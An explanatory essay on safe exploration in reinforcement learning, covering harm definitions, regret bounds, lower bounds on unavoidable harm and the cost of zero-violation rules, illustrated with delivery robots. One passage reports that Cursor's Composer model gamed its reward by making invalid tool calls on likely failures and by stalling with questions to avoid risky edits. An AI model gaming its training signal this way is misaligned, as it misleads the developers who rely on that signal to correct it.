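# Can an AI system learn where danger lies without ever causing harm?

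## What counts as harm, and what it means to learn without causing it

Safe exploration is the study of machine learning systems that must learn from their own actions in settings where a wrong action does damage. Most of the work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and shifts towards whatever scored well. This method depends on making mistakes, which are harmless when a program loses a million games of chess against itself but can do damage when it steers a vehicle or a surgical tool. Researchers want to know how few mistakes such a program can make and still learn.

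Suppose a cooler-sized delivery robot has learned to get around in a warm city and then meets its first icy pavement. Through its cameras the ice looks like wet asphalt, which it has crossed safely thousands of times. It could learn the difference by driving on, but it might slide into someone. It could instead refuse every surface it has no record of, but then it would also refuse gravel, wet leaves and fresh paint, and never learn that nearly all of them are safe. In December 2022 a man out walking in Cambridge, England, found a delivery robot stuck on a frozen kerb with its wheels spinning, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Icy weather in Cambridge, England, interferes with delivery robot's path* (2022). Spinning on a kerb may do no harm, but the same loss of grip at the top of a ramp could send a robot into a pushchair at the bottom. A robot with no data on ice cannot tell beforehand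 which will happen.

### Hazards, violations, incidents and catastrophes

*Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), defines a hazard as a condition that may cause harm. Ice on a ramp is a hazard from the moment it forms, whether or not a robot comes by. Harm is the damage itself, such as a broken wrist, a smashed window or a leaked medical file. A violation is one occasion on which a system breaks a stated safety limit, whether or not it causes harm. For example, a robot commits a violation without causing harm if its operator caps its speed at 6 km/h and it slides down an empty ramp at 9 km/h.

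Harm without a violation is harder to deal with, because a limit covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics robot went through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, and two days later a robot from a competitor, Coco Robotics, hit another shelter. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Serve's chief executive said that three sensors had failed at the same moment. Serve changed its software to slow its robots near bus shelters only after the crash, so before then a robot could have kept to every speed limit in its software and still gone through the glass. A robot can also stay within a limit until harm is unavoidable. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that is still inside its permitted area but moving too fast to stop before the edge.

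An incident is an event in which harm actually occurs, as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many regulators borrow, uses the term. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. So the shelter crashes were incidents. A robot that brakes a hand's breadth from the glass has had a near miss, which the OECD classes as a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a safety engineering paper, puts near misses in a separate category. This seems cleaner, since a near miss is an event and a hazard is a state of affairs. Some definitions instead count near misses as incidents. *Open Problems in AI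 Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces this disagreement through laws and databases.

The word "catastrophe" needs the most care because it has two senses in AI safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any error that nobody can repair or make up for later, whatever its size. The first Chicago shelter had been repaired within a few weeks of the crash, so that incident was not a catastrophe in this sense. A robot that tips the only print of a family photograph into a storm drain has caused a small catastrophe. Elsewhere in AI safety, the word refers to the scale of the harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their most advanced models are safe, quotes a definition that involves "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths".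 The two senses overlap because deaths are irreparable, but they also differ because lost money can often be recovered.

Whether an error is irreparable can also depend on the learner. Popular Science describes a video of a Coco robot going under flood water in Los Angeles. If the water ruins the machine, a learner that consists of that one robot can't learn anything more, but a learner that draws on the experience of a whole fleet loses only the price of a robot, and the other robots can go on learning.

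### The learning set-up

Theorists simplify this to a loop. At each step the learner observes a situation (researchers call this the "state"), picks an action and receives a reward. The next situation usually depends on that action. For the robot, the situation might be its camera images, position and battery level, the actions might be steering, braking and waiting, and the reward might be 1 for each on-time delivery. The policy is the rule that assigns an action to every situation, and learning means changing the policy based on experience.

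*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) sorts the research by how safety enters this loop, either as a separate limit or as part of the reward. With a separate limit, every step carries a cost as well as a reward, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the learner must collect as much reward as it can while keeping the total cost at or below a threshold *d*. When safety is part of the reward, a dangerous action either brings an enormous negative reward or leads into a trap, a situation from which only poor rewards follow. This is mathematically simpler, but it works only if the designer has weighted the danger correctly. Gao and colleagues cite results from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, in which learners trained on reward alone scored highly on the task but incurred large safety costs.

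The standard measure of how well learning goes is regret: the gap between what the learner achieved and what a better-informed decision-maker would have achieved. Plaut and colleagues take as their yardstick a mentor, meaning a person or system that the learner can ask what to do in the present situation. Over *T* steps,

regret(*T*) = mentor's expected total reward − learner's expected total reward,

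with both starting from the same situation. Some regret is the price of learning, so theorists ask for regret that is sublinear, which means that it grows more slowly than the number of steps and the average per step falls towards zero. If regret grows like the square root of *T*, it comes to 100 after 10,000 steps (0.01 per step) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per step). The field calls such a learner "no-regret", which is a slightly unfortunate name. If each unit of regret were a broken bus shelter, this learner would break them ever more rarely and would never stop.

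### Why most theory assumes that every error can be made good

Nearly all algorithms with proven regret bounds work essentially by trying everything. This approach relies on the assumption that any error can be offset by doing well enough later.

Suppose the robot must learn about ten kinds of surface, tries each one twenty times, and loses at most one delivery per bad trial. It then loses at most 200 deliveries to exploration. Over a million steps, that averages 0.0002 per step, and the average keeps shrinking as the run gets longer. Now suppose one of the surfaces is thin ice over a canal, and a robot that falls through never comes back. A fall loses every delivery the robot would have made afterwards. If the chance of falling in during those early trials is *p* and the run lasts *T* steps, the expected loss is roughly *p* times *T*. The average loss per step stays near *p* however long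 the run lasts, so regret is no longer sublinear.

Theorists rule out cases like the canal by assuming that the learner can recover from its mistakes. In the simplest problems, where an action has no effect on later situations, it is enough to assume a fixed limit on the loss from any single step. Where actions do have lasting effects, theorists usually assume either that the learner is reset to a starting point after each attempt or that it can get from any situation to any other.

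Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious version of this problem, which arises because some definitions of regret compare the learner only with the best it could have done from its current state. Once the robot is at the bottom of the canal, every action is equally useless, so its measured regret from then on is zero. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one untried action leads to lasting reward and the other to lasting ruin, a learner that has entered Hell counts as a success by this measure. A low-regret guarantee therefore means little unless we know what the learner is being compared with.

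Some real settings do allow resets, but usually because people provide them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that improved a shared policy from their own successes and failures. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. After each attempt, operators marked it as a success or a failure and put the scene back in order. A dropped phone is useful data in that setting, but operators can't undo an injury to a pedestrian in the same way.

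### Three meanings of "never"

The claim that a system "never breaks its safety limit" can mean that it is certain to stay within the limit, that it is highly likely to, or that it does so on average, and these are very different guarantees.

Certainty means that no possible run contains a violation at any step. A robot that stays in its depot is certain never to hit a pedestrian. The same is true of a robot with perfect knowledge of what is dangerous, provided its brakes work, so even certainty depends on assumptions.

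Safety with high probability over the whole run means that the chance of having no violations at any step is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance. If δ is 5%, about 95 of 100 identical fleets would finish without a violation. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of violations in the other five, which might have one each or hundreds.

It is easy to mistake a small risk per step for a promise of this kind. Take a risk of 1 in 10,000 per delivery, with each delivery independent of the others. The chance of at least one violation in 10,000 deliveries is

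1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. Ten thousand deliveries is not many. Ohio State University has 125 delivery robots that typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026), so it gets there in a week. The risk figure is invented and has nothing to do with Ohio State's actual safety record, but the traffic is real. Over the nearly 235,000 deliveries of its 2025–26 academic year, the same risk would produce 23 or so violations on average, and the chance of a clean year would be below one in ten billion. To bring the chance of any violation that year down to 5%, the risk per delivery would have to be about 1 in 4.6 million.

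A limit on the average is weaker still, because it caps the expected total cost but lets individual runs exceed the cap. The 1-in-10,000 robots average one violation per 10,000 deliveries. Another fleet could have the same average with no violations in nineteen stretches of 10,000 deliveries and twenty on one icy morning in the twentieth. Its chance of a violation in any given stretch is 5%, compared with 63% for the first fleet, but its bad day is far worse. Some formulas also discount the future, which Gao and colleagues note makes later violations count for less. At a discount of 1% per step, a collision at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight of one at the start. However, if costs can't be negative and the permitted average is exactly zero, violations have probability zero.

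Published guarantees tend to mix these meanings. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, its algorithm keeps the *expected* cost of every episode (one complete attempt at the task) within the limit throughout learning. This covers more than most guarantees do, but a single unlucky episode can still exceed the limit. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "zero constraint violation" in its subtitle, but this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and only after an initial estimation phase during which the learner may exceed the limit by a bounded amount in each episode.

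### Training, testing and release

It also matters when the harm happens. Vignola and colleagues observe that many algorithms for learning under a safety limit guarantee safety only at convergence, once learning has settled down. Violations before that point hurt nobody if training takes place in a simulator, but they are the main concern if it takes place on a pavement. Testing can do harm too, and the line between testing and release isn't always sharp. The Chicago robots were operating under a city pilot programme, which was nominally a trial but involved real customers and passers-by. Harm in development can also be non-physical. Perset and Aranda mention that training a model on proprietary material could infringe copyright before anyone has used the model.

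These phases come in order for a frozen system, one whose behaviour no longer changes with experience after release. A deployed system that keeps learning, however, is still training while in service, so harm during training is harm to the public. A system can keep learning even if its model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are fixed. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can store records or skills in a memory and reuse them later without any change to its weights.

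Such systems already exist. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots whose shared policy keeps improving as they work, because homes and shops keep producing objects, requests and rare failures that earlier training didn't cover. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through a set of tests. Each version stays fixed while it is in service, but the system as a whole keeps learning from one version to the next.

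Some of what Composer learned was unwelcome. It works by calling tools, for instance to read a file, and the training process originally threw away any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Neither habit was catastrophic, but a frozen model could not have picked up either after release.

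## Why trial and error alone must sometimes cause harm

A smarter robot would be no safer beside the canal if it had no information about the danger. The "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues shows why. The robot can't tell the good action from the ruinous one beforehand, and it can't undo either.

Call the actions left and right, and let Heaven pay 1 per step and Hell 0. Heaven is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other. Suppose the learner goes left with probability *q*. It has seen nothing yet, so *q* has to be the same in both worlds. Its chance of ending up in Hell is

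1 − *q* if Heaven is on the left, and *q* if Heaven is on the right.

These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. In that world the expected regret over *T* steps is at least *T*/2, or 5,000 after 10,000 steps. No algorithm can do better than tossing a coin, because the only evidence arrives after the choice.

Suppose the learner can also stand still, which pays 0.5 per step, and has one untried action, which may be Heaven or Hell. A learner that tries the action with probability *q* expects to lose *q* × 0.5*T* if it is Hell and (1 − *q*) × 0.5*T* if it is Heaven, so it loses at least *T*/4 in one of the two worlds. It can now avoid harm for certain, but only by giving up any chance of Heaven. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) proves that regret likewise grows in proportion to the number of steps for controllers that must stay safe in both of two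 plausible worlds. There is therefore a floor, meaning a least harm that any learner must risk under stated assumptions, only if the learner must also perform well. Liaw and Plaut, whose learner may abstain, conclude that no meaningful regret guarantee is possible without some further assumption.

A learner can get into similar trouble even after it has collected plenty of data, if its model of the world predicts only average outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes two environments in which an agent can take a short crossing or a detour. In one, the crossing always works. In the other, it strands the agent permanently with probability *p*. The model makes the same predictions in both environments, so a planner that relies on it behaves the same way in both. If an episode lasts 100 blocks of time, the crossing takes 20 and *p*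 is 0.2, the planner loses at least 8 blocks across the two environments combined. A planner that weighs the separate outcomes by their correct probabilities loses nothing in either. Better engineering can therefore remove this kind of loss, unlike the loss from the coin toss in Heaven or Hell.

### A hundred unrelated actions

Most learners can choose among more than two actions, many of them harmless. Suppose a learner has 100 untried actions, 10 of which do harm. The harm is visible the first time the learner tries a harmful action, and the learner can continue afterwards. The actions are unrelated, so trying one doesn't reveal which others are harmful. How much harm the learner does then depends on what we ask of it.

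| Task | Harms on average |
|---|---|
| Find one safe action | 0.11 |
| Find ten safe actions | 1.1 |
| Find the best action, if the learner recognizes it on trying it | 5 |
| Sort all 100 actions into safe and harmful | 10 |

To get the figure of 0.11, imagine that the learner works through the actions in random order and stops at the first safe one. Any given harmful action does harm only if it comes before all 90 safe ones. Each of those 91 actions is equally likely to come first, so the chance is 1 in 91, and ten harmful actions give an average of 10/91. The learner looking for the best action meets any given harmful one beforehand half the time, hence 5. A complete map costs exactly 10 harms, because the learner can't identify a harmful action without trying it. (If it knew in advance that there were exactly 10, it could sometimes skip the last few, and the average would drop to 9.89.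 Even a scrap of prior knowledge saves a little harm.)

The minimum harm therefore depends on what the system has to learn as well as on its environment. A delivery robot that needs one safe route to a customer's door has an easy task. If its owner wants to know about every alley in the city, the robot will have to try the dangerous ones too.

The numbers also hold only if the learner survives each harm. If a single harm ends the run, the learner takes about eight safe actions on average before a harmful one, and it never finishes learning which actions are harmful.

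### Harm that strikes only sometimes

The hundred actions are a simple case of a result by Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. A learner chooses among slot machines, each with a fixed probability of doing damage when used. If the standard is that damage must never happen, the learner can try the machines and drop each one the first time it does damage. It never drops a flawless machine, and each harmful machine does damage exactly once. The total harm is therefore finite however long the run lasts, whereas regret in such problems normally grows without limit.

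Rare harm takes longer to find. A machine that does damage with probability μ takes 1/μ uses on average to do so for the first time. Ten machines that always do damage can be found in ten uses of them, while ten that do damage once in 100 uses take 1,000 on average, with ten harms in both cases. If the learner picks at random from a hundred machines, the expected time to find all ten, by Castellano and colleagues' formula, is at most 226 rounds in the first case and about 22,600 in the second. The learner also can't tell when it has found them all unless it knows how rare the rarest harm is. A machine that has done no damage in 500 uses might be safe, or it might do damage once in 1,000.

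A single harm is enough to reject a machine only because the standard is zero harm. If we accepted machines that do damage up to 10% of the time, a single harm would prove little, since acceptable machines would sometimes do damage too. Castellano and colleagues handle this with a running score that rises with every harm and falls with every harmless use. The learner stops using the machine once the score passes a threshold.

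Say the learner must tell machines that do harm on more than 10% of uses from those that do harm on 5% or fewer, and may wrongly drop a machine of the safer kind 5% of the time. Each harm then adds 0.69 to a machine's score, each harmless use subtracts 0.054, and the learner drops the machine when its score reaches about 3. Even a machine that did harm on every use would do so five times before the learner dropped it. A machine just above the 10% limit would last for about 150 uses on average and do roughly 15 harms. Ten such machines would do about 150 harms, compared with ten under the zero standard. The learner can reduce the harm by dropping machines on less evidence, but it then drops more of the good ones, as Castellano and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with 1,000 machines.

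They also show that the expected number of unsafe choices is finite in problems where an action has later consequences. However, the proof relies on two strong assumptions, that every possible outcome has at least some fixed probability and that the learner can sample any action in any situation as often as it likes, even after a failure. The bound can also be large. With 100 situations, four actions in each, outcomes no rarer than 1 in 100 and damage that takes up to five steps to appear, it is about 1.4 million samples. Castellano and colleagues admit that the bound is loose, but the simulated robot they trained to keep clear of walls in a small square room still had two million episodes to learn in.

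### What good performance costs

Some theorems show that a learner can find every unsafe action after finitely many harms. In others, the harm grows forever because dangers can lie arbitrarily close to the safety limit.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) give every situation a danger score between 0 and 1 and set a limit. Whenever the learner enters a situation above the limit, they add the excess to a running total, which safe steps do not reduce. With *S* situations and *T* steps, they prove that any learner that performs well in every environment must, in some environment, build up a total excess of order √(*ST*). Performing well only requires an average regret of at most 1/24 per step, which any learner with a sublinear regret guarantee achieves given enough steps.

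The proof uses a more elaborate version of Heaven or Hell. In the delivery robot's case, there are 100 streets. One has no customers and is within the limit in every possible world. The other 99 are full of customers, and in the bad world all of them are over the limit by a tiny amount. There are also 99 better worlds, each with one busy street within the limit. The robot must look for that street to earn anything in the better worlds, but looking for it breaks the limit in the bad world.

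The robot's readings of danger are noisy, so it needs many of them to detect a small excess. For a run of a million steps on these streets, the proof sets the excess at about 0.005. Detecting that takes about 40,000 readings per street, or four million for all 99, so the robot runs out of steps before it can detect the excess. With these numbers, the proof gives an expected total excess of at least 147 in the bad world, spread over more than 29,000 violations.

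Those violations are all minute, like going at 6.06 km/h when the limit is 6. The noise, by contrast, has a standard deviation as large as the whole cost scale. The growth in total excess also depends on the tiny margin, which the proof makes smaller for longer runs. If every danger exceeds the limit by at least some fixed gap, Xiong and colleagues' own algorithm stops the total excess from growing with *T*, apart from logarithmic factors. It still can't reduce the total to zero, because it starts with no information and treats every situation as safe. But the √(*ST*) result is mainly about learners that can't tell 6.06 from 6, and it gives no reason to think that robots must keep having serious failures such as falling into canals.

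Xiong and colleagues also prove that a safety limit can make a task harder to learn. In their example, an unsafe option has a clearly higher reward than the others, so a learner with no limit soon settles on it. A learner that has to avoid it must choose among safe options with almost equal rewards, and telling them apart takes many trials. In one version, regret after *T* steps grows like the fourth root of *T* without the limit and like the square root with it. After a million steps, that is about 32 against 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

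Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) give another square-root lower bound in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, and draw the practical lesson that a system should take its risks early. Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates for untested actions and penalizes apparent danger, with a penalty that rises as the run goes on and as violations mount up. It therefore explores freely at first and has a good estimate of the dangers for the rest of the run. This seems sensible for a fleet that risks only scuffed paintwork, but it would be terrible advice near a canal, where a robot could be lost for good. The analysis doesn't account for permanent losses because every episode starts afresh, with any robot lost in the previous one restored.

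More recently, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, measured how hard the dangers are to spot in a particular environment, rather than in the worst one. Their measure is roughly the number of tries it takes to rule out the unsafe actions. If an action exceeds the limit by a gap *g*, the number is of order 1/*g*², which is 100 for a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 for a gap of 0.01. Some actions are harmless in themselves but occasionally lead to a situation with no safe way out. For these, Zuo and colleagues divide the number for that situation by the chance of reaching it. If such a situation takes 100 tries to recognize and the learner reaches it once in 1,000 attempts, the result is 100,000. For a family of simple environments, they prove that no reliable method can use fewer tries than this measure, up to a constant factor.

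This work gives a good reason to distrust a record of steady costs, because an action's measured cost can stay steady until the one time it is enormous. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm therefore learns about rewards faster when they are steady, but it doesn't treat steady costs as a sign of safety. If there is a fixed gap, its total excess grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of episodes. Without a fixed gap, the excess grows with the square root of that number.

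### Learners that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that get no fresh starts. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that follows computable probabilities, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it then is. This guarantee is weaker than sublinear regret because it does not count any ruin the agent has already brought on itself. They prove that an agent with this guarantee still ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

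To see why, pick any behaviour, such as driving off the quay, and suppose that the agent has done it a few times and then stopped for good. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in this environment doing it once more would bring maximum reward forever. There the agent would be missing out forever, which breaks the guarantee. So it can never stop. It must try every computable behaviour again and again, in every kind of situation that keeps coming up. If each attempt has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most

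(1 − ε)^*n*,

which falls to zero. With ε at 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

The theorem's only assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action there comes close to maximum reward forever. This seems realistic. An agent is "incapacitated" when destruction is permanently out of its reach. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing a great deal else. Even a pen, for example, gives a patient in a psychiatric hospital the means of self-destruction. Their argument is fair for destruction in general, but a particular danger might be put out of reach without such a loss, for instance by a railing along a quay. The agent's destruction or incapacitation is certain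 under the theorem, but it could be a very long way off.

The obvious response is to give up the guarantee. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he chose not to find out. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can make the same decision. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 per step from then on, though the date may never come. At the outset, the agent's expected value is 0.5875 if it tries the second action once and 0.5 if it never does. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the date never comes at 102 in 103. Trying again would then have an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops and never learns whether it is missing the larger reward. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an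 agent called Mentee, which leaves the exploring to a mentor.

Experiments show something similar over much shorter periods. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varies how hard it is to get out of a trap, and compares learners that are reset after each episode with learners that must carry on from wherever they are. As the trap became harder to leave, every method without resets ended up in it, and so did methods designed for safety. Some had learned recovery manoeuvres, but these worked only while the machine had enough force to get out. Learners with resets kept learning normally. A method called MoReFree, which plans with a learned model of the world, ended up with a policy that crossed the trap at speed and never got stuck, but only after it had been caught in the trap while exploring.

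### Which real hazards are like this

These proofs rely on worst-case environments, unrelated actions, or dangers that give no warning. Real hazards seldom have all three features.

A worst-case bound means that for every learner there is some environment that defeats it, but the streets of Chicago were not designed to defeat a particular robot's software. If one untried surface in 1,000 is dangerous, the risk in trying a new one is 0.1%, far below the 50% in Heaven or Hell. Even so, a robot that tries enough new surfaces will probably have an accident eventually. The robot also needs some reason to believe the figure of one in 1,000, which already amounts to prior knowledge.

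Real actions are also mostly related. Black ice is much the same from one street to the next, so a single slip can teach a learner about all of it. Serve Robotics applied what it learned from one broken shelter to bus shelters in general. When dangers fall into kinds, the harm depends on the number of kinds rather than the number of dangerous places. If the ten harmful actions in the example were all icy surfaces, and the learner could recognize ice after meeting it once, completing the map would take one harm instead of ten. The learner does have to receive the lesson, though, and the robot that hit the next shelter belonged to a different company.

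Many dangers also come with warning signs. Ice may look like wet asphalt to a camera, but a thermometer can show that it is freezing outside, and a robot's wheels begin to slip before it slides away. A robot that tests a new surface slowly, on level ground with nobody near, gets most of the information while causing very little of the harm. But the warning can come too late. Xiong and colleagues call a situation "potentially unsafe" if nothing has gone wrong yet but every possible action has some chance of leading to an unsafe situation. A robot that first detects its wheels slipping at the top of a steep ramp may already be in a potentially unsafe situation.

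The theory best fits hazards that people have designed to be unguessable. One example is a phone that erases itself after ten wrong codes. There are 10,000 four-digit codes, and the phone rejects a near miss like any other wrong code. Someone guessing at random has a 0.1% chance of unlocking the phone before it erases its data, which the owner may not have backed up. Buried mines are a similar hazard.

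Harm is also hard to avoid when the danger depends on facts the system can't observe. A robot clearing litter can't see that a scrap of paper is the only print of a photograph, and a software agent freeing up disk space can't tell from a file's name that nobody kept a copy. Moving slowly doesn't help in these cases, but asking someone might.

Ice, glass and flood water are much easier to learn about safely, because one patch of ice resembles another and there are usually warning signs. For hazards like these, trial and error should cause far less harm than the worst case in the theorems. It will usually still cause some, because some robot has to be the first to encounter each new kind of danger, and the early signs may not be enough to save it.

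## What a learner gives up if it never takes a risk

A delivery robot that never leaves its depot breaks no safety rules, but it also makes no deliveries. Cautious software can unintentionally produce similar behaviour. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which the planning software rates every way forward through a dense enough crowd as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

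*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a related problem that control engineers have known about since the 1960s. A cautious controller acts more weakly the less certain it is about the effects of its actions. Weak actions produce little evidence, so the controller stays uncertain and may stop learning altogether. Engineers call this the "turn-off phenomenon". Cohen and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which agents never stop trying things and eventually suffer a disaster.

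Take again the version of Heaven or Hell where the learner can stand still for 0.5 per step, and suppose a rule says that the chance of entering Hell must be at most δ. The learner can then try the unknown action with probability at most δ in either world. If the action in fact leads to Heaven, it loses at least

(1 − δ) × 0.5*T*.

Over 10,000 steps, that is 5,000 if δ is zero and 4,950 if δ is 1%. A zero-harm rule therefore replaces a minimum amount of harm with a minimum loss of performance. Most real learners do better, because they can collect some evidence through actions already known to be safe. How much performance they lose depends on how much they can learn from that evidence.

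### The best option within reach

Many methods start from a setting known to be safe and work outwards. The learner tests that setting, uses the result to judge similar ones, then tests those that are almost certainly safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) acknowledges that this approach cannot, in general, find the best setting overall. It can find only the best one the learner can reach from its starting point by safe steps. The optimality guarantee in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) has the same restriction.

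*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling systems in which heat and sound interact, gives a simple example. A dial runs from 0 to 16 and is safe between 0.5 and 9 and again between 12.5 and 15. The best setting is 14. A learner that starts in the lower safe range finds the best setting in that range but never reaches 14, because it would have to test the unsafe settings in between. More time wouldn't help, but starting with a few data points from near 14 could.

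Some learners miss good options even when a safe route exists. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that when no safety violations are allowed, existing methods of a common type either break that limit or achieve very little. One reason is that some methods respond to an unsafe policy by reducing violations as fast as possible and ignoring the reward. Suppose a street has customers and a ramp with one icy side and one gritted side. The best policy is to use the street and keep to the gritted side, but such a method can learn to avoid the street. In a small example, Wagner and colleagues show that the learner never becomes more likely to go where the reward is. If it starts out going there 10% of the time, it never earns more than a tenth of the best possible reward.

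Their remedy is to require only a fixed fraction of the fastest possible cost reduction at each update, which leaves room to improve the reward as well. In its idealized form, this method converges to the best reward available at zero cost. It can therefore correct this kind of overcaution, but it assumes that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where violations do no damage.

### Evidence that comes too late

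*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* analyses the harder problem of a learner that must be safe from its first real action. The controller starts with a list of plausible models of the world. Its chance of committing any violation during the whole run must stay below a small limit under every model on the list. The paper calls this uniform safety, a natural requirement because somebody has to approve the controller before anyone knows which model is true. The controller can still change its behaviour as data come in. Its regret is measured against an informed controller, which knows the true model and is safe under it.

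The central idea is commitment, meaning the first action that would leave the robot no safe way to continue if a still plausible danger were real. If the robot is at the top of a steep ramp that may be dry or icy, rolling over the edge is a commitment, because on ice it could neither stop nor turn back. Its wheels would grip or slip within a second, showing whether the ramp is icy, but the robot can get this evidence only by rolling over the edge, so it can't use it to decide whether to do so.

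Only evidence from before that point can justify the decision. The paper calls this precommitment information and measures it in nats, a unit in which each additional nat multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by about 2.7 in a typical case. The main theorem implies that

regret ≥ *G* × (½e^(−*I*) − α) − a small correction.

Here *G* is the reward the controller can get only by committing, *I* is the most information any safe controller could collect beforehand, and α is the largest chance of committing that the safety rule allows if the danger is real.

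The formula reflects the fact that a controller's choices can depend only on what it has observed. If its observations look much the same whether the ramp is dry or icy, it must roll over the edge about equally often in both cases. A safe controller almost never does so on ice, so it will rarely do so on a dry ramp either. If *I* stops growing while *G* grows in proportion to the length of the run, regret also grows in proportion to that length.

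### A device that may be worn

The paper's main example is a device that may be healthy or worn. In each round the controller sends a command *u* between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of *u*. On a worn device, the command also uses up θ*u*² of a limited thermal headroom, where θ is the wear rate. The headroom never recovers, and letting it fall below zero is a violation. A healthy device has a wear rate of zero, so it can run at full power forever. After each command, a sensor measures θ*u* plus random noise.

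Say the starting headroom is 4, the wear rate of a worn device is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the run lasts 1,000 rounds. The paper sets the permitted chance of a violation at 1/*T*², which here is one in a million. The information available before commitment is then at most

θ × headroom / (2 × noise²) = 1 × 4 / 2 = 2 nats.

Testing gently or waiting longer doesn't get around this limit. A command *u* would use up *u*² of a worn device's headroom and provides *u*²/2 nats of information, so each unit of headroom yields half a nat whether the controller uses it in one burst or over a thousand rounds. The bound on regret stays positive until the information reaches about ln(1/2α), or 13.1 nats. Two nats correspond to odds of about 7 to 1 that the device is healthy, and 13.1 nats to odds of about 500,000 to 1.

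A controller that always treats the device as worn does best by spreading the headroom evenly. It sends a command of about 0.063 every round and earns √(4 × 1,000), or about 63 in total. A controller informed that the device is healthy earns 1,000.

A cleverer safe controller could commit after a lucky run of readings, but on average it still wouldn't get most of the way to 1,000. The simplified formula above doesn't show this, because it guarantees a regret of only about 63 here. (The cautious controller's reward is about the same only by coincidence.) The exact version of the theorem gives a much stronger bound. With these numbers, a safe controller can commit on a healthy device at most about 18% of the time, so its expected regret is at least about 769.

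However, the example is extreme in two ways. First, the healthy device doesn't wear at all. If it wore at a quarter of the worn device's rate, even an informed controller could earn only about 126 in 1,000 rounds, and 63 would look much less bad. Second, the operator tolerates only a one-in-a-million chance of overheating a worn device. If the operator accepted a 10% chance, the threshold would drop to about 1.6 nats, less than the 2 available, and the theorem would no longer guarantee any loss.

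Tolerating small violations can also improve performance a lot. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, consider problems such as choosing a mixture of drugs whose benefits and side effects are both uncertain. Methods that permit no violations must spend a long time near doses already known to be safe, and their regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds. If the learner may try anything that could plausibly be safe, regret grows only like the square of the logarithm of that number. After a million rounds, that is about 190 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The total excess over the safety limit grows just as slowly, provided we ignore violations smaller than some fixed tolerance. Chen and colleagues argue that ignoring them is often acceptable, because a slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has practically the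 same effect on a patient. It would make no sense to ignore small violations when the danger begins abruptly, as at the edge of a canal.

If the limit has to stay strict, better hardware might help the controller, but better statistics won't. Suppose the device in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* recovers 0.1 units of headroom per round. The controller can then keep testing, and it collects enough evidence to commit after about 240 rounds. Replacing the original sensor, which detects wear only while it is happening, with a gauge that shows how much headroom is left would be even faster. The controller could send one full-power command, which uses up a quarter of the headroom if the device is worn, then switch the device off and read the gauge repeatedly. Each reading adds half a nat of evidence, so about 28 readings are enough.

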